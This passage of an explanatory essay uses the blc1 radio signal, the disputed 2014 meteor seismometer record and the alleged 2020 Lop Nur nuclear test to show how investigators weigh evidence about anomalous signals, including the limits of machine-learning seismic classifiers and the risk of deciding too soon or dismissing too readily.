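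Sheikh and colleagues still had to explain why blc1 itself did not clearly appear in the OFF recordings. They conclude that its strength happened to vary in time with the telescope's schedule. The software had selected blc1 because it fitted the schedule, so this coincidence is much less surprising than it would be for a single signal chosen in advance. If each of 64 related signals had a 1% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one would is $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%, and the team suggests there may have been hundreds of such signals.

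Finally, the researchers observed the star again, in three sessions in November 2020 and five 12-hour days in 2021, and found nothing within 2 kHz of the original frequency. This absence is weaker evidence of interference than the lookalikes are, because a transmitter near the star could have stopped. The researchers never found the devices responsible, but they could still identify the signal as interference because it belonged to a family of human-made signals.

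They could identify blc1 only because the observatory had recorded a wide band of frequencies and kept the 111 rejected signals. If the software had saved only its best candidate, blc1 might still be unexplained.

### A meteor or a passing vehicle

In the next case, a human cause was a more ordinary explanation than the natural one proposed. A NASA catalogue lists a fireball off Papua New Guinea on 8 January 2014, travelling at 44.8 km/s. Astronomers Amir Siraj and Avi Loeb argued that it came from outside the Solar System and that a seismometer on nearby Manus Island had recorded its sound. They used that record to narrow the fireball's location to about 16 square kilometres. An expedition then collected small metallic spheres from the seafloor, which Loeb and his colleagues attributed to the meteor.

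The signal began about five minutes after the fireball, which is about how long sound, at roughly 0.3 km/s, would have taken to reach the station 86 km away. Siraj and Loeb also matched three peaks in the record to three flashes of light. But Fernando, Mialle and colleagues (2024), in *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'*, found the peaks only faintly in the vertical motion and not at all in the horizontal. The flashes were 0.1 seconds apart, while the seismic signal lasted nearly a minute.

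#### A direction that followed a road

Fernando and colleagues examined the ground motion and found that the signal consisted of Rayleigh waves. These waves travel along the surface and move the ground in an ellipse, so researchers can estimate their direction with a three-component seismometer. Sound arriving directly from a meteor would not be expected to produce this motion.

The direction changed by about 90 degrees a minute, or 0.026 radians per second. When a source moves across the line of sight at speed $v$ and distance $r$, the direction to it changes at a rate of $v/r$. To match the observed rate, a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h would have to be about 380 metres away. A source 86 km away would have to travel at about 2.3 km/s and cover more than 200 km in the roughly 100 seconds that the change lasted. A meteor at 44.8 km/s is fast enough, but it would cover that distance in about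 five seconds.

A similar signal had occurred a few minutes earlier. It began in the south-west, moved round to the north over about 100 seconds and faded. After a pause of about three minutes, the supposed meteor signal began in the north and moved back to the south-west. A road near the seismometer runs in these directions. Fernando and colleagues suggest that a vehicle drove up the road, stopped near a hospital and drove back.

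They also searched two weeks of data for signals of similar length and shape, and found far more by day than by night, as expected from traffic. This pattern is only general support for traffic as the cause, because the supposed meteor signal came in the quiet hours. (The paper gives the local time as 1:10 am, but 17:10 UTC is 3:10 am at UTC+10.) The four other very similar signals that occurred within about 100 minutes matter more. At that rate, the chance of one beginning within two minutes of the meteor's expected arrival is about 15%, so the match in timing is weak evidence for a meteor.

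The second seismometer in Siraj and Loeb's analysis, in Queensland, showed no arrival at the time they gave. A third, at Port Moresby, lay between the other two in roughly the same direction and also showed nothing.

Fernando and colleagues used a fixed rule to find similar signals. They used no machine learning in their analysis and mention none in their description of the earlier work.

#### What remains of the original claim

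Even without the seismometer record, Siraj and Loeb can argue that the expedition searched roughly the right area, because the catalogue also gives a position for the fireball. They had used the seismic signal to narrow that position down.

Fernando and colleagues think the catalogue's position for the meteor is probably wrong. Three of the CTBTO's infrasound stations, which record very low-frequency sound, detected what was probably the meteor. The team's best estimate of its position is about 170 km from the catalogue's. They also cite an earlier study in which fewer than half of the catalogue's positions agreed with other measurements to within the stated error.

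Their conclusion that the spheres almost certainly didn't come from the meteor depends on how much one distrusts the catalogue's position for the meteor. The infrasound estimate has a 90% uncertainty region of 227,000 square kilometres, and the expedition sampled 0.06 square kilometres of it. If the meteor could have been anywhere in that region, the expedition had almost no chance of finding its remains. But the region includes the catalogue's position, so infrasound alone doesn't rule that position out. If the catalogue had even a one-in-three chance of being right, the search would have been much more likely to succeed. The evidence that the seismometer recorded a vehicle is much stronger than the evidence about the spheres.

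### The event near Lop Nur

The cause of the seismic event near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 is still in dispute. At a disarmament meeting in Geneva in February 2026, US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test. Eleven days later, another US official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the accusation and gave details of the magnitude 2.75 signal recorded in Kazakhstan. Yeaw said the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale.

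Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. A motive to accuse China makes the accusation itself weak evidence, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

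On 6 February, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February he said that the organisation could not confidently assess the cause of the two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible, since an event can be too small to match the characteristics of a test. But anyone who read only the first might have thought that the network had recorded nothing.

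#### What the wave ratios show

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation that watches for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. It found that the P waves were strong relative to the S waves, which can indicate an explosion. But it said earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when only one high-quality station recorded them, and that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Ben Dando, who leads its seismology and verification work, told NPR that the signal was weak and could still be natural, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

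A single station is a serious limitation because an earthquake does not send out waves equally in all directions. For an idealised vertical fault whose two sides slide past each other, the ratio of P to S amplitude at an angle $\phi$ from the fault is

$$\frac{A_P}{A_S} = \left(\frac{v_S}{v_P}\right)^3 |\tan 2\phi| \approx 0.19\,|\tan 2\phi|$$

where $v_P$ and $v_S$ are the speeds of the two waves. The P waves are larger than the S waves in only about 12% of horizontal directions. If an explosion shows this pattern 90% of the time, seeing it at one station gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. Seeing it at three stations in unrelated directions would give about 400. Real rock scatters waves and blurs the pattern, so these numbers only illustrate how much additional stations can add.

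Two people could reason correctly from the same record and reach different odds. With a ratio of 7.5, someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 for an explosion would end up at about 1 to 13, while someone who started at even odds, perhaps because of secret intelligence, would end up at 7.5 to 1.

#### One explosion or two events

Two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created, or from earthquakes, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). An explosion and its collapse should occur in the same place, but the CTBTO statement's coordinates for the two jolts are about 59 km apart. Location error could explain the gap. At a distance of 720 km, a one-degree error in the waves' measured direction moves the estimated source by about 13 km, and NORSAR said it could not determine the location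 precisely.

| Observation | Nuclear test | Natural earthquake | Mining blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong P waves and weak S waves at one station | Expected | Possible in some directions | Expected |
| Two events 12 seconds apart | Possible, if a cavity collapsed | Possible | Possible, if there were two blasts |
| Estimated positions 59 km apart | Requires a large location error | Possible with two earthquakes | Requires a large location error or two mines |
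| Magnitude of about 2.75 | Requires a very small or muffled explosion | Common | Common |

Yeaw rejected a mining blast, but the published wave ratios alone don't rule one out, because a mining blast is also an explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the region's data for 21 to 23 June by comparing them with recordings of earlier events. The search found 30 events, 20 of them between 6:00 and 15:00. An even spread over the day would put about 11 in those hours. Kitov takes this concentration as a hint that most of the events came from mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 9:18 UTC, falls within the same hours, but analysts have not reviewed the 30 events, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test.

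The more small events there are, the less it means that one occurred near the test site. If ten a day were spread evenly over the area Kitov searched, one would occur within 60 km of any given point about every five days. They actually cluster, so the rate near Lop Nur could be much lower. If US intelligence had independent reasons to suspect a test that afternoon, a matching seismic event would be good evidence. If analysts had instead searched years of recordings for something suspicious near the site, they would probably have found something even if there had been no test. The public accounts don't make clear which happened.

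#### The muffling hypothesis

US officials say China muffled the test by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that puts the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and the likely reduction in harder rock at 20 to 40. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. In such rock, a decoupled 300-tonne explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, far below the CTBTO network's limit of roughly 500 tonnes.

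Decoupling makes a secret test physically plausible, but it also makes the claim that one took place hard to check. Michigan Public (2026) reports that before the CTBTO described the two events, arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis had found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data and said decoupling might explain why. Since decoupling can explain both a weak signal and no signal, neither gives much support to the claim unless independent evidence shows that China had built a suitable cavity.

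The public evidence is consistent with both a small explosion, nuclear or otherwise, and natural earthquakes. The US government may have better evidence that it has not published.

### Could a learned classifier settle it?

In *Not My Fault*, geologist Lori Dengler guesses that AI is one reason the 2020 event resurfaced (Dengler, 2026). She writes that machine learning has greatly improved the ability to tell explosions from earthquakes, because it can use details of the waves as well as the balance of P and S energy. Neither Yeaw's published remarks nor the CTBTO's statements mention machine learning, and Kitov's method matches waveforms against stored examples without training a neural network.

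A classifier that works well in one setting may fail in another, as the Czech model trained only on 1990s records did at a modern station. That model distinguished earthquakes from mining tremors, not from explosions, so its failure doesn't measure how well an earthquake-explosion classifier trained elsewhere would perform at Lop Nur.

Lop Nur is an especially difficult place for such a classifier. Dengler counts ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest was more than two magnitude units larger than the 2020 event, with about 140 times the wave amplitude. A classifier trained on those tests and the region's many small earthquakes could learn to identify explosions by their large size, and would then miss any small test. Scaling each record to the same amplitude wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because smaller events also tend to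 produce higher-frequency waves.

Developers could use mining blasts as examples of small explosions, but miners often fire a row of charges in sequence, which produces a different signal from a single blast. Chemical explosions designed to imitate a secret test would be better examples. The US National Nuclear Security Administration set one off underground on 30 September 2026 to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an imitation of a decoupled test. Recordings of it could help fill the gap in the training data, although the rock and cavity shape at Lop Nur might be different.

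A fair test would hold out an entire region and all of its smallest events, and include mine collapses as an unfamiliar class. It would also have to measure very precisely how often the classifier mistakes natural events for explosions. In a region with ten small natural events a day, a 1% error rate would produce about 36 false reports of explosions a year.

Analysts can identify larger events by comparing them directly with known examples, without a learned classifier. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The 2020 event was roughly a hundred times weaker in amplitude, so there is far less signal to compare.

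### The cost of deciding too soon

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

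In terms of the odds formula, Petrov noticed that $P(D\mid A)$ was low, because a country starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to launch only five missiles. He could reason this way without knowing about the clouds, as long as he allowed for the possibility that something he couldn't name had caused the warning. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

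Most scientific cases are much less urgent. Nobody had to decide within minutes whether blc1 was an alien transmitter, and the Lop Nur accusation came more than five years after the event. But a public accusation can do harm long before scientists establish what caused the signal, for instance if a country uses it to justify resuming its own nuclear tests.

### Dismissing a real event

Too much caution can also lead to error. The absence of a detection, which investigators often treat as evidence that nothing happened, is weak evidence if they were unlikely to detect the event. If a network would detect an event with probability $r$ and almost never raises a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a real event by about $1 - r$. This divides the odds by 100 when $r = 0.99$ but lowers them by only 10% when $r = 0.1$.

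For small events near Lop Nur, $r$ may be low. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's reviewed catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. For 22 June 2020, the catalogue lists one event in the area Kitov searched, while the automatic waveform search found 12. The listed event came 80 minutes after the alleged test and was too strong to be a plausible candidate. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km from the site in the public seismic records it checked, but none at the site itself.

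According to Kitov, the Soviet Union once set off a nuclear explosion in an existing cavity at Azgir, and seismic stations outside the country did not detect it. An analyst who assumed that no detection meant no explosion would have been wrong.

Rejecting one piece of evidence does not disprove the event it was supposed to show. The seismometer on Manus Island probably recorded a vehicle, but infrasound stations detected what was probably the meteor. Similarly, if the wave ratios from Kazakhstan turned out to be worthless, China might still have carried out a test that day.

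Investigators can avoid both errors by classifying an event as unidentified until the evidence improves, and by stating what evidence would change their minds. For blc1, that evidence was a set of similar signals that clearly came from human technology. Sheikh and colleagues recommend observing the same star with two telescopes far apart at the same time, since local interference is unlikely to affect both. For Lop Nur, the evidence could be waveforms from more stations, radioactive material traceable to a test, or an inspection of the site. The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events, but only after it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it.
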